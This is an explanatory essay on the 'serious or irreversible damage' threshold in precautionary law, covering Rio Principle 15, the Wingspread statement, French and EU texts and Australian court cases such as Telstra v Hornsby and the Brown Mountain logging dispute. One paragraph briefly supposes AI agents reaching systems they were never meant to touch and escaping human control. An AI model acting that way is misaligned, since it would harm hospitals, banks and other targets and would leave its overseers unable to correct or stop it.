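# The "serious or irreversible damage" test in precautionary law, and whether frontier AI would meet it

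## What the Rio Declaration, the Wingspread statement and EU law say

The precautionary principle is a rule of environmental and health law. In its common form, uncertainty about a threatened harm is not a sufficient reason to delay measures against it; some versions go further and require the measures. The environmental lawyer Nicolas de Sadeleer, in *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law*, counts some 60 multilateral treaties that contain the principle, under more than a dozen definitions. Most versions set conditions, together called the trigger, which an authority must show are met in order to rely on the principle. One condition, the damage threshold, sets how grave the threatened harm must be. The best-known threshold is "serious or irreversible damage", from the Rio Declaration of 1992. Another condition is scientific uncertainty about whether a harm will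 occur, how likely it is, how large it would be or what would cause it.

Lawyers distinguish precaution from an older idea, prevention, which concerns risks that people already understand. Gyula Bándi, in *Commentary on Strasbourg Principle no. 15*, traces prevention in international law to the Trail Smelter arbitration of 1941, a dispute over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. The fumes' effect on crops was already understood. Precaution covers cases where that knowledge is missing. According to de Sadeleer, the authority then acts without definitive proof that the activity causes the harm, or that the harm will occur at all. Banning asbestos today is prevention, but restricting it before anyone had proved the link with lung disease would have been precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses asbestos to explain why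 people wanted such a principle, since proof often arrived too late to prevent severe damage.

The precautionary principle originated in West Germany in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "principle of foresight". According to Bándi, it first appeared in international law in the *World Charter for Nature* (1982), a resolution of the UN General Assembly. The Charter ruled out activities likely to cause irreversible damage to nature. Anyone proposing an activity that posed a significant risk had to show that its benefits outweighed the potential damage, and where people did not fully understand the possible adverse effects, "the activities should not proceed".

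Ten years later governments settled for much less in the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, a list of 27 principles that 178 states adopted at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro (Stakeholder Forum, *Review of Implementation of the Rio Principles*, 2011). Günther Handl (2012), in *Declaration of the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment (Stockholm Declaration)*, describes the drafting as exceedingly difficult. A final text emerged only because Tommy Koh, the chairman of the preparatory committee, pushed it through, and it went to Rio as "the chairman's personal text". European governments wanted the Declaration to call precaution a "principle" but failed, so Principle 15 uses the term "precautionary approach". Some people, including US policymakers, prefer "approach" because it sounds less binding; de Sadeleer considers the dispute semantic and uses the two words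 interchangeably. The Maastricht Treaty put the "precautionary principle" into European law the same year as the Rio summit.

### Principle 15, phrase by phrase

Under the first sentence of Principle 15, states "shall" apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities", to protect the environment. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", the second sentence bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

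"According to their capabilities" ties what a state must do to the means it has. Handl reports that in 2011 an international tribunal refused to give developing-country status any special legal weight when it worked out a state's environmental obligations, and looked instead at the capability that particular state had available. On that view, a poor country with a good fisheries laboratory would not be held to a lower standard on fisheries because it is poor.

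The damage threshold is "threats of serious or irreversible damage", so the damage need not have begun. "Serious" is a matter of degree. The fullest attempt to define it is in *Third Leg of the Tripod*, a chapter from a study of precaution in international law. The chapter identifies facts that leave less room for opinion: how long the harm would last, how far it would spread, and how much of the threatened thing is left. The smaller the remaining population, the sooner the loss of a few animals becomes serious. The harm is plainly serious if habitat loss, hunting and disease decimate lions across Africa. Reasonable people will differ about the loss of a quarter of the lions in one national park, and the chapter offers no formula for settling such cases.

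*Third Leg of the Tripod* finds that, in practice, states use "irreversible" both for strictly final losses, such as the extinction of a species, and for harm that is irreversible for practical purposes, such as desertification or the severe depletion of a fish stock. People could undo the second kind of harm, but only at a cost or over a time that makes restoration impractical. Some scholars the paper cites put the line at recovery that would take several human generations.

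"Lack of full scientific certainty" covers a great deal, because almost all environmental science falls short of full certainty. De Sadeleer lists some of the reasons: a discipline may be too young to explain cause and effect, there may be too many variables to separate their influence, or the data may be missing, out of date or contradictory. The phrase bars a state from insisting on complete proof but doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. *Third Leg of the Tripod* excludes "mere speculation", and courts have largely had to work out for themselves the least scientific support a threat needs before they will treat it as real.

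"Cost-effective measures" in Principle 15 are best read as the cheapest ways of reaching a given level of protection, whether or not the benefits exceed the costs. The climate convention, which governments also adopted in 1992, supports this reading. It repeats most of Principle 15 and adds that climate measures should be cost-effective so as to secure global benefits "at the lowest possible cost". A government can still argue that a particular measure costs too much for what it achieves.

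Scholars dispute whether all this creates a duty to act, partly because of the grammar. The second sentence is a double negative, in which a *lack* of certainty is *not* a reason for delay, so it rules out one excuse but doesn't require any action. Derek Turner and Lauren Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone who takes no precautions at all fully complies with the sentence, provided they don't justify themselves by citing scientific uncertainty. For example, a ministry could openly decline to restrict a pesticide because farmers would lose income, and still comply. Erik Persson (2016), in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, agrees that the Rio wording is about what not to do.

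*Third Leg of the Tripod* argues the other side. It reasons that a ban on postponing a measure assumes that the measure should be taken, and that never taking it means postponing it indefinitely. It adds that nearly all precautionary texts use words like "shall" and "must", and hardly ever "may". It concludes from these texts and from state practice that a state has a right to act where there are reasonable grounds to fear significant harm, and a duty to act where the harm would also be serious or irreversible. But it concedes that, strictly read, the wording still seems to allow social and economic reasons for inaction.

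Turner and Hartzell's reading is the stronger one if the second sentence is taken alone. A duty has to come from the "shall" in the first sentence or from the treaties and state practice around the Declaration. Principle 15 also may not bind anyone, since Handl notes that conference declarations are formally not binding. It could still bind all states as customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do because they believe they must. De Sadeleer thinks precaution may have reached that status, at least regionally, while the United States has questioned it.

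### Rio, Wingspread and the EU treaty compared

Two other texts matter nearly as much as Rio. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) at a meeting in Wisconsin, and it had no legal force of its own. Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which now contains the Maastricht clause, provides that EU environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle", alongside preventive action, the correction of damage at its source and the rule that the polluter pays. The last column of the table shows who bears the burden of proof, meaning who must produce the evidence on a disputed point and loses that point if the evidence is missing.

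| Text | Harm | Knowledge | Measure | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | "Serious or irreversible damage" to the environment | Anything short of "full scientific certainty" | Cost-effective measures; uncertainty is no reason to postpone them | No rule |
| Wingspread statement | "Threats of harm" to human health or the environment, however small | Some causes and effects not yet fully established | "Precautionary measures" of no stated kind, after a look at all the alternatives | The proponent of the activity carries the burden of proof |
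| EU treaty, Article 191(2) | No threshold; the general aim is a high level of protection | No rule | An environmental policy based on the principle | No rule |

Compared with Rio, the Wingspread statement has almost no damage threshold. Turner and Hartzell read its damage condition as "any harm at all", and ask what that would mean for someone who uses a little weed killer in a kitchen garden. With a threshold this low, what the statement requires depends almost entirely on the meaning of "precautionary measures". The phrase could mean any of four things that Turner and Hartzell distinguish: giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, or preparing in advance to repair it. Depending on the meaning, the gardener might only have to read the label. Turner and Hartzell also complain that the statement's central sentence, which is in the passive voice, leaves open who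 must take the measures and who pays for them.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Rio as the weaker of the two because it only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, while Wingspread instructs that measures "should" be taken. Persson thinks this makes little practical difference, since neither text specifies which measures to take. That seems fair for the central sentence of the Wingspread text, the only one Persson quotes, but it is harder to accept for the next sentence, which covers the burden of proof. If a company and a regulator both lack good evidence about a new chemical, the company loses the argument under Wingspread, whereas Rio's wording does not determine who loses.

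The EU row is nearly empty because the treaty names the principle without defining it. The clause is still binding. As De Sadeleer points out, it uses the word "shall", so both the EU institutions and the member states have to apply it when they act on the environment. The European Commission, in a communication of 2000, and the EU courts have since supplied the missing conditions, and the result is some of the most detailed law on the principle.

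### "Serious or irreversible", "serious and irreversible"

Drafters have raised and lowered the damage threshold with very small changes in wording. OSPAR, the treaty that protects the north-east Atlantic, does not require serious or irreversible damage. De Sadeleer reports that "reasonable grounds for concern" about hazards to human health or harm to marine life are enough. The 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks has no damage threshold either. France raised the threshold by replacing "or" with "and", so the damage must be both serious and irreversible.

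France gave its Charter for the Environment constitutional rank through *Loi constitutionnelle no 2005-205 du 1er mars 2005* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2005). In the English text of the *Charter for the Environment* published by the Constitutional Council, France's constitutional court, Article 5 applies where damage, though unpredictable in the present state of science, "may seriously and irreversibly harm the environment". Public authorities must then have the risk assessed and adopt temporary measures proportionate to it. The test looks deliberately narrow. In the National Assembly's committee report on the bill, *Rapport sur le projet de loi constitutionnelle (n° 992)*, Nathalie Kosciusko-Morizet (2004) described the use of Article 5 as exceptional and subject to three conditions.

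A hypothetical case shows why the conjunction matters. A factory wants to discharge a new solvent into a lake. Tank experiments suggest that the solvent could kill nearly all the fish, but nobody has shown that it would do so once diluted in the lake. If the fish did die, the harm would be serious but reversible, because the solvent would break down in about ten years and the authorities could then restock the lake from neighbouring lakes.

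Under Rio's "or", serious damage is enough, so the facts meet the threshold and the regulator may not put off a cost-effective limit on the discharge merely because the tank experiments are inconclusive. Under the French "and", the same facts fall short because the lake would recover. Article 5 then puts no obligation on the regulator, and the constitutional argument against waiting for better data is lost. Article 3 of the Charter still obliges everyone, within the conditions the law sets, to foresee and avoid damage they may cause, and the ordinary law on water pollution still applies.

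Now suppose the solvent spares the fish and breaks down in a week, but wipes out a variety of water snail that lives only in that lake. Rio's wording covers this loss because it is irreversible, however much the snail matters, as long as the loss counts as damage. The French wording covers it only if the loss is also serious, because it uses "and" where Rio uses "or". The French text therefore applies in fewer cases, but it demands more when it applies because it contains a plain command to public authorities, which Principle 15's second sentence lacks.

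### The damage condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy

The most useful account of what these formulations share is Neil Manson's, from a 2002 paper that Turner and Hartzell take as their starting point. Manson argues that every version has a damage condition, which specifies the harmful effect; a knowledge condition, which specifies what people must know about the link between the activity and that effect; and a remedy. If an activity meets both conditions, which lawyers would together call the trigger, the remedy follows. In Principle 15, the damage condition is serious or irreversible damage, the knowledge condition is something less than full certainty, and the remedy is cost-effective measures without delay.

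Splitting the principle up like this shows where a given version goes wrong. Manson constructs one version, the "catastrophe principle", that combines the most extreme damage condition with the weakest possible knowledge condition. Under this principle, we should take precautions against an activity if it could conceivably cause a catastrophe. But the precautions could conceivably cause a catastrophe too. Manson compares this problem to a familiar objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible punishment for unbelief is infinite. The objection is that there could also be a god who punishes people for believing on those grounds. A bare possibility supports the precaution and its opposite equally, so it cannot guide a choice between them.

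The obvious fix is to require more evidence of a threat. Turner and Hartzell point out that this can go too far, since the more evidence the principle requires, the less it covers the uncertain cases it exists to handle. They doubt that any wording can be both precise and plausible. That may be too pessimistic, because courts routinely apply standards like "reasonable" without defining them exactly. Still, no choice of damage threshold will remove the difficulty, because it lies in the knowledge condition.

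Where Manson has three parts, the philosopher Per Sandin uses four dimensions: the threat, the uncertainty, the action, and the command, meaning how firmly the principle requires action. The fourth is helpful because the dispute over whether Principle 15 creates a duty is about its command, and people can agree on everything else in the text and still disagree about that.

Sandin also divides the threat itself into severity, irreversibility and preventability. Preventability is included because precautions against something inevitable would be pointless. Sandin also gives the example of someone crushing a boulder for gravel, which is irreversible but hardly matters. Persson concludes from this example that irreversibility calls for extra precaution only when the loss is also severe, and adds that what is lost must be irreplaceable, a requirement that none of the standard texts contains. Philosophically,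 this is closer to the French "and" than to Rio's "or". Rio's drafters may have had a practical reason to prefer "or", since an authority then doesn't have to prove both points about a harm that nobody yet understands.

Irreversibility also depends on what one is trying to protect. Manson imagines a dam that will kill all the native trout in a river. Decades later, people could remove the dam and restock the river with trout from elsewhere. Persson answers that the damage is irreversible if the aim was to protect the native trout, but may not be if the aim was to have fish to eat. If the fish in the solvent example were a strain found nowhere else, restocking the lake would not bring them back, and the harm that failed the French test would pass it. Scientists can tell the regulator whether the strain is unique, but Persson insists that the people affected should decide whether its uniqueness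 is worth protecting.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them, including agents that write software and operate computers with little supervision. Researchers, governments and some of the developers fear that someone might use a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon, or to attack the computers of hospitals, banks or power grids. They also fear that an agent might do similar damage without anyone intending harm, by pursuing a task through systems it was never meant to touch. The gravest fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Some researchers think this could end in human extinction, and others regard it as conjecture. A crippled hospital network is a grave harm that people can usually repair, whereas extinction is irreversible. Principle 15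 and Article 191(2) concern the environment, so anyone who applies their conditions to these harms is arguing by analogy.

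## The Australian test: a phone mast and a logging dispute

Australian statutes contain almost the same sentence as Principle 15, and Australian judges have had to work out what it means for particular roads, quarries and forests. The New South Wales version leaves out Rio's "cost-effective" and adds two pieces of guidance. Decisions should rest on careful evaluation, to avoid serious or irreversible damage "wherever practicable", and on an assessment of "the risk-weighted consequences of various options". The second means comparing the options by how bad their results could be and how likely they are.

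In 1993, Justice Stein refused to license a council to take or kill endangered animals, including the giant burrowing frog, on bushland where it wanted to build a road (Preston 2006, *Ecologically Sustainable Development in the Courts in Australia and Asia*). He called the precautionary principle "a statement of commonsense". A year later, Justice Talbot, in the same court, called it a "political aspiration". Neither description gives officials a way to decide when the principle applies. Brian Preston, the court's chief judge, addressed that question in March 2006 in *Telstra v Hornsby*.

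### The phone mast

Cheltenham, a suburb in north-west Sydney, had poor mobile coverage. The phone company Telstra proposed to put two panel antennas on the roof of the local recreation club, and the club agreed. Residents feared that the radio waves would damage their health. Hornsby Shire Council's officers recommended approval, but the council refused, and Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales. *Getting connected with the precautionary principle* (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006) explains that the court stood in the council's place and could decide the application afresh.

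The objectors asked the court to apply the precautionary principle even if the antennas met every safety standard. Preston held that the trigger has two parts. There must be a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, and there must be scientific uncertainty about that damage. The two thresholds are cumulative, so a failure on either ends the argument. He listed eight factors that may bear on whether the threatened damage is serious or irreversible:

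- how far the threat reaches, from local to international;
- how large the possible impacts are, on natural and human systems;
- the perceived value of the threatened environment;
- when the impacts would come and how long they would last;
- how complex and connected they would be;
- whether people could manage them by means that are available and acceptable;
- how concerned the public is, and whether that concern is rational and has a scientific or other basis in evidence;
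- whether people could reverse the impacts, and how long, difficult and expensive that would be.

Preston attached no weights to the factors and set no score that a threat must reach, so two judges could apply the same list and disagree. Several of the factors overlap with the duration, spread and scarcity that *Third Leg of the Tripod* uses to make "serious" less a matter of opinion. Preston's list also includes whether people could manage the damage. On that factor, an oil spill in a harbour with booms and a trained crew counts as less serious than the same spill on a remote reef.

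Read literally, the uncertainty threshold would exclude nothing, so Preston required "considerable scientific uncertainty" and gave three factors for judging it. The first is how much evidence there is that serious or irreversible harm might occur. The second is how much uncertainty there is and of what kind, for example whether it comes from the methods used or from gaps in basic knowledge. The third is whether research could reduce the uncertainty at a reasonable cost and within a reasonable time. The principle also does not apply if the damage is almost certain, since that calls for prevention instead.

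The thresholds interact, but Preston's (2017) explanation in *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle* is confusing. He reports a suggestion that greater potential damage calls for a lower degree of uncertainty, but his examples show the opposite. He pairs a rule about "serious or irreversible" damage with a threat that is "highly uncertain", and a rule about mere "potential adverse effects" with one that is "highly certain". The examples better fit his stated reason, that precaution should be easier to trigger when more is at stake. On that reading, an authority may act on weaker evidence when the potential harm is graver.

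A threat still needs a minimum of evidence to count, and speculation or intuition is not enough. Preston took his standard, "reasonable scientific plausibility", from de Sadeleer. Empirical data must make it reasonable to envisage the harm, though scientists need not agree about it. A purely theoretical risk can also qualify if it comes from a rigorously formulated hypothesis that at least a minority of scientists support.

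The residents' case failed at the damage threshold. Telstra's expert and a court-appointed expert testified that emissions from the antennas "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect". The council relied mainly on objectors with no expertise in the subject. Nobody had produced evidence of a threat, so the question of scientific uncertainty did not arise and the principle did not apply. According to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the emissions complied with the adopted health and safety standard and the court granted consent on conditions. Justice Pain had rejected a similar argument in the same court in 2004, over a mast whose emissions were well below the limit. She declined to impose conditions stricter than the evidence and the standard justified.

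Public concern is one of the eight factors, but the court also considers the basis for that concern. Preston found that the residents' claims had no reasonable foundation in evidence, and Bateman and Cashmere report that he gave little weight to the residents' perceptions.

The legal scholar Jacqueline Peel criticised this approach in a 2007 article. As Preston summarises her argument, a community may be just as rational as a scientist when it decides that a risk deserves precautions, even if nobody has shown the risk to be plausible. Courts that insist on plausibility leave people to bear any risk that fails this test, however little the activity is worth. Preston replies that the statutes refer to "scientific" certainty, and that without the requirement the only possible precaution would be to ban any project as soon as someone alleged a grave threat. Precautions can also do harm, which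 was the problem with Manson's catastrophe principle. The reply is convincing for the mast, because experts had examined the emissions and could not conceive of an effect. It is weaker for a technology that nobody has studied, because a court can then infer very little from a lack of evidence.

### Brown Mountain

Four years later the same test led to the opposite result. VicForests, a company owned by the state of Victoria, planned to log four coupes, or blocks of forest marked out for felling, in the valley of Brown Mountain Creek in the far east of the state. They covered about 91 hectares of old-growth forest. Loggers started on another coupe in the valley in October 2008, and Environment East Gippsland, a conservation group, sued to stop them moving on to these four. The group could rely directly on the precautionary principle because the code of practice for timber production required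 VicForests to comply with it.

In the Supreme Court of Victoria's *Environment East Gippsland Inc v VicForests* (2010), Justice Osborn adopted Preston's analysis and reduced it to five questions:

1. Is there a real threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment?
2. Is there material scientific uncertainty about the threat?
3. If so, has VicForests shown that the threat is negligible?
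4. Can adaptive management deal with the threat?
5. Is the proposed measure proportionate to the threat?

Adaptive management means letting an activity go ahead in steps, monitoring it, and adjusting the limits as evidence comes in. A measure is proportionate if it goes no further than necessary to achieve its aim and its costs are reasonable for the protection gained. The questions aren't specific to forests, and a regulator could ask them about a chemical plant or an AI model.

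Osborn set a low bar for how likely the damage must be. Borrowing from a 1980 negligence case, he held that a remote risk can still be real, as long as it is not "far-fetched or fanciful". A South Australian court had earlier taken "threat" to mean a likelihood or probability, which would exclude many risks that pass Osborn's test. But he was stricter about evidence. There must be scientifically plausible scenarios or models of the harm, so a confident prediction without them would not count. He also quoted the European Court of Justice's *Monsanto* judgment, which required scientific evidence to adequately substantiate a risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a species could therefore count as a real threat if a biologist can explain how the loss would happen.

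Osborn rejected the group's broadest argument, that VicForests breached the principle simply by logging old-growth forest without surveying it first. He agreed that such surveys were highly desirable, and found that the department responsible for the forests thought so too. But evidence that surveys are generally desirable did not show that there was a threat in these coupes, or that a particular measure there would be proportionate, so the group had to make its case species by species.

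The judge's reasoning is clearest for two frogs, the giant burrowing frog and the large brown tree frog. Nobody had recorded either frog in the coupes. Dr Gillespie, the group's frog expert, thought both were present and that the 100-metre strips of forest VicForests planned to leave along the creek would not necessarily protect them. Osborn found that losing essential habitat threatened serious and irreversible damage. Gillespie's evidence also showed large gaps in knowledge of the frogs' distribution, biology and conservation, which satisfied the second question. VicForests could not show that the threat was negligible, because it called no frog expert.

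On the last two questions, Osborn found that surveys would substantially reduce the uncertainty, at limited cost and within a reasonable time. VicForests relied on Ian Ferguson, a forestry professor, who said that the coupes held scarce types of timber and that stopping the harvest there would affect jobs. Osborn answered that waiting for a survey need not end logging, and that Ferguson's concerns about timber supply covered some 15 years, far longer than a survey would take. VicForests could still sell the trees later if they were left standing for now.

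The table gives his findings and orders for each species. The zones are areas in which the rules restrict or forbid logging.

| Species | What the judge found | What had to happen before logging | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-footed potoroo, a small marsupial | Present in three of the four coupes | Creation of a special management zone and an area of retained habitat | Existing conservation rules |
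| Greater glider and yellow-bellied glider | Exceptionally high densities | Creation of a protection zone of about 100 hectares | Existing conservation rules |
| Giant burrowing frog and large brown tree frog | Threatened and probably present, with no adequate surveys | Surveys of all four coupes in suitable weather | Precautionary principle |
| Powerful owl and sooty owl | Some of the areas set aside for them were modelled habitat where nobody had detected either owl | Completion of a review of the owl areas across East Gippsland | Precautionary principle |
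| Spot-tailed quoll, a marsupial predator | Threatened with extinction; ideal habitat in the coupes, but no adequate surveys | Surveys of all four coupes in the breeding season, and a completed review of its reserves if anyone found one | Precautionary principle |

The judge did not need the precautionary principle for the potoroo and the gliders, because surveyors had found the animals and existing rules already set out what must follow. He made no order for two other species in the dispute, the Orbost spiny crayfish and the square-tailed kite. He also rejected a claim about old trees with hollows, where many of these animals nest or shelter, because the logging rules had recently changed to protect such trees.

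The owls needed a different remedy from the frogs. Rohan Bilney, an owl researcher, had heard sooty and powerful owls around the coupes. Existing rules would have protected a nest or roost, but the calls did not locate one precisely enough to draw a reserve around it. The main uncertainty was whether the wider system of owl reserves worked. In February 2009 officials told their minister that East Gippsland had met its targets for areas set aside for the owls. By October the department's director of biodiversity policy estimated that only about 100 of the 131 areas for sooty owls, and 80 of the 100 for powerful owls, were based on actual records of the birds, with the rest based on modelled habitat. A survey of four coupes could not have settled whether the system worked, so Osborn barred VicForests from logging until the department had completed a review of the owl areas, which was already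 under way.

Environment East Gippsland had asked for an injunction against harvesting the four coupes and for declarations that any logging there would be unlawful. Osborn granted a conditional injunction that would lapse once the department's biodiversity director was satisfied that the surveys, reviews and new zones were complete. He thought a court should restrain only what is unlawful, and the logging was unlawful because it would go ahead without these steps. The results could also change the facts behind any permanent order. The department could draw new zones and had already paused the logging after the first surveys, so he saw no reason to expect it to ignore what the next ones found.

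### Shifting the burden of proof

The order of the five questions determines who must prove what. Environment East Gippsland first had to show a real threat and material uncertainty. VicForests then had to show that the threat was negligible, and if it could not, the court had to assume that serious or irreversible damage would occur. This is milder than the Wingspread statement, which puts the burden of proof on the proponent from the outset. Preston justified this shift in *Telstra* by arguing that by the time anyone proves an activity harmful, it may be too late, too difficult or too costly to change course.

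Peel objects that shifting the burden of proof suggests a developer must prove the absence of risk. A stronger form of the objection is that nobody could meet this burden, because if a threat is uncertain enough to trigger the principle, the evidence that would disprove it is also missing. Preston replies that the developer only has to show that the risk is negligible, not that there is none.

Suppose that nobody understands how a rare frog breeds, but surveys have found it in 200 valleys and a logger wants to fell the trees in a corner of one. The logger cannot rule out harm to the frogs, but can show that the harm would make almost no difference to the species. The option of showing this is more important because Osborn's low bar for a "real" threat admits some risks that turn out to be too small to matter.

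The reply answers only part of the objection. A court usually hears all the evidence in one trial, so a judge who has found material uncertainty about a grave threat is already close to finding that the developer has not shown the threat to be negligible. VicForests made the point easy to decide by calling no frog expert, but a developer could call every expert in the field and still fail if the necessary data would take decades to collect. Preston's third uncertainty factor is whether research could reduce the uncertainty within a reasonable time. That affects whether the principle applies, but it doesn't help a developer once the burden has shifted.

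The burden is tolerable because a developer who fails to meet it may lose fairly little. If the developer fails, the court assumes that the damage will occur and weighs it against social and economic factors. The principle does not give the damage overriding weight, so the project can still go ahead. Peel would drop the assumption and have decision-makers compare the risk-weighted consequences of different options. Preston doubts that anyone would take an unproved threat seriously in such a comparison unless they first had to assume it was real. He has a point, because without that assumption, doubts about the evidence could count against protection at every stage, which the principle is meant to prevent.

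### From surveys to refusals

Courts have chosen a wide range of measures once the trigger is met, and often they only delay a project until someone has collected better evidence. Stein said in the 1993 frog case that refusing the licence did not necessarily end the road scheme, since new information might justify a licence later. In Western Australia, a tribunal refused new housing near a sand quarry and stockpiles of bauxite waste until the developer had monitored airborne dust. The developer did so and lost again in 2014, partly because climate change was likely to make future dust seasons worse than the year it had measured.

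An authority can also leave a margin for error. In a 2006 case about a proposed retirement village, scientists were unsure how much of an endangered woodland community grew on the site. Justice Bignold resolved the doubt by assuming that the community was widespread.

Adaptive management suits cases where developers can start small and monitor the effects. Preston describes a limestone quarry that might have harmed stygofauna, tiny animals that live in groundwater. The court let the quarry go ahead on condition that the operator monitored the animals and adjusted its work according to the results. Preston insisted that this is not a "suck it and see" approach, because the authority must fix the goal in advance and the monitoring must be good enough to give statistical confidence in the outcome. Someone must also review the results periodically and enforce any changes needed.

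New Zealand's Supreme Court added a further requirement in a 2014 case about salmon farms. Before relying on adaptive management, a decision-maker needs evidence giving reasonable assurance that this approach will reduce the uncertainty and control the remaining risk. A promise to monitor is easy to make, but monitoring cannot prevent damage that is invisible until it is complete or that cannot be stopped once it starts.

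The strictest response is to refuse a project outright. A South Australian court refused consent for tuna farms in Spencer Gulf because it found that they would be ecologically sustainable only under adaptive management, and that nobody could put a workable scheme in place. In 2013 the New South Wales court refused an open-cut coal mine because the promised precautions, including protecting habitat elsewhere as compensation, were unlikely to prevent serious and irreversible harm to an endangered ecological community.

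The test is awkward to apply to global harms because judges apply it to one project at a time. In *Gray v Minister for Planning and Others* (2006), Justice Pain of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court considered both thresholds in relation to the greenhouse gases from a proposed coal mine. The dispute was over the mine's environmental assessment, a study done before the decision to approve or refuse the mine. Five years later, she cautioned that the state's planning law works locally, application by application, and is not directed at worldwide problems such as climate change. Estcourt, in *The precautionary principle, the coast and Temwood Holdings*, takes this to mean that such problems are a consideration in planning cases but not necessarily a decisive one.

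That article finds rules that governments write in advance more promising. Victoria's planning policy, for instance, required authorities to plan for a sea-level rise of at least 0.8 metres by 2100. A set figure means that people don't have to debate the state of climate science for each proposal to build near the coast.

### Later judgments in Victoria and the federal courts

Before Brown Mountain, Osborn had considered the principle in *Western Water v Rozen* (2008), a dispute over building houses in a drinking-water catchment. He found that a planning tribunal had failed to recognise "the true nature of the precautionary principle". When the dispute returned to the Supreme Court as *Rozen v Macedon Ranges Shire Council*, the court held that a threat of serious harm is enough, even if the harm is reversible. The word "or" in the statute supports this reading, which matters in a water catchment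 because a water company can usually clean up a polluted reservoir.

A conservation group lost a later logging case in 2012, when the Supreme Court of Victoria found in *MyEnvironment v VicForests* that the protections already in place for threatened animals left no real threat of serious or irreversible damage. An appeal failed. Existing safeguards can therefore defeat a claim at the first question, before any burden shifts. VicForests had also offered safeguards at Brown Mountain, in the creekside strips and surrounding reserves, but lost because Gillespie's evidence cast doubt on whether they would protect the frogs.

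The broadest order came in 2022, in a case about the greater glider, one of the species at Brown Mountain. Environment East Gippsland sued VicForests again, this time with Kinglake Friends of the Forest. Justice Richards held that the precautionary principle required VicForests to survey coupes for greater gliders before logging in two large forest regions, East Gippsland and the Central Highlands. Where surveyors found gliders, VicForests had to leave the animals' home ranges unlogged. In the areas it harvested, it had to keep at least 60 per cent of the eucalypts' basal area, a measure of how much ground the trunks cover. VicForests appealed and lost in 2023.

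In 2010 Osborn had refused to impose a general duty to survey, but the two rulings are compatible. He objected that the evidence showed only that surveys were desirable in general, and did not connect them to a particular threat. Richards had evidence about a particular species and how logging affected it across both regions, so she could base a general order on a specific threat. Besides requiring surveys, her order fixed in advance what VicForests must leave standing whenever it found the gliders.

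Federal judges have read similar words more narrowly. Under the national environment statute, the minister must "take into account" the principles of sustainable development, including precaution, when deciding whether to approve a project. According to the law firm Maddocks, all three judges of the Full Federal Court agreed to dismiss a challenge to one such approval. In a joint judgment, Justices Jackson and Kennett added a third condition to Preston's two, that the decision must also postpone measures to protect the environment. Maddocks considers this a departure from how the principle is commonly applied.

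The extra condition rests on a literal reading of "postponing", similar to Turner and Hartzell's reading of Principle 15. A minister might approve a road through the habitat of a rare possum and attach every protective condition that anyone has proposed. The approval may still be a bad decision, but it doesn't postpone any measure, so on this reading the principle would not apply.

The minister also has a weaker duty than VicForests had. A decision-maker who must take a principle into account need only be mindful of it, and may then give more weight to jobs or transport. VicForests had to comply with the principle, which is why Osborn could hold that logging without the surveys would be unlawful. A claimant could therefore win under one statute and lose under the other on the same evidence.

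## The Wingspread statement and San Francisco's precaution ordinance

The Australian cases began with residents or conservationists trying to show a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement said that the American public already had too much to prove and that companies should bear the burden of proof instead.

The Science and Environmental Health Network, a consortium of environmental organisations, convened the meeting on 23–25 January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Racine, Wisconsin. *The Precautionary Principle in Action*, a handbook for campaigners by Tickner, Raffensperger and Myers, explains the grievance that agencies usually acted against a chemical only after someone had proved it harmful, when often nobody had checked. In 1984 the National Academy of Sciences found that 78 per cent of the chemicals in highest-volume commercial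 use lacked even minimal toxicity testing. Some fourteen years later, 43 per cent of about 3,000 high-volume chemicals still had no basic toxicity data.

One participant, Gordon Durnil, had led the US delegation to the International Joint Commission, a US-Canadian body that studies the Great Lakes. When the commissioners asked scientists what they knew about the effects of pollutants, the scientists said they knew nothing for sure. The commissioners then asked what the scientists believed from experience, and the answers convinced Durnil that it was time to try to eliminate the discharges. In 1992 the commission called for phasing out all persistent toxic substances in the lakes, with or without full proof of damage.

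The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* lists 32 participants, including a farmer, a Swedish chemicals official and Pamela Resor, a member of the Massachusetts House of Representatives. It gives their affiliations "for identification purposes only", so it didn't commit even their employers. It could gain legal force only if a legislature adopted it. Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues reported in *The Precautionary Principle* (1998) that Resor had already introduced a precautionary bill, and that by March 1998 it was being redrafted to reflect the meeting.

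### Four demands

The operative part of the statement has four sentences, each making one demand. The first is to take precautionary measures when an activity raises threats of harm, even if scientists have not fully established some causes and effects. This sentence sets no minimum standard of evidence, and the participants filled the gap differently. The organisers' fact sheet refers to "substantial scientific evidence of any kind". Peter Montague, another participant, told Californian regulators in 2003 that a "reasonable suspicion" was enough. A cluster of illnesses around a factory might justify suspicion years before anyone had substantial evidence.

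The second demand puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. In the handbook, Tickner and colleagues take this to mean proving that the activity will not cause "undue harm", a lower standard than proving it harmless. They would also have proponents monitor the effects of their activities and post a bond to cover the worst possible consequences. Under the fact sheet, a proponent could meet this burden by showing that a technology was "safe or necessary" and that nothing better was available. A hospital might keep using a toxic sterilising gas, for example, if it had no other way to clean certain instruments.

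The third demand is an open and democratic process that includes the people who might be affected. The handbook's reasoning, which resembles Peel's criticism of the Australian courts, is that what to do when the science is unsettled is a policy question, and that waiting for more research is itself a policy choice.

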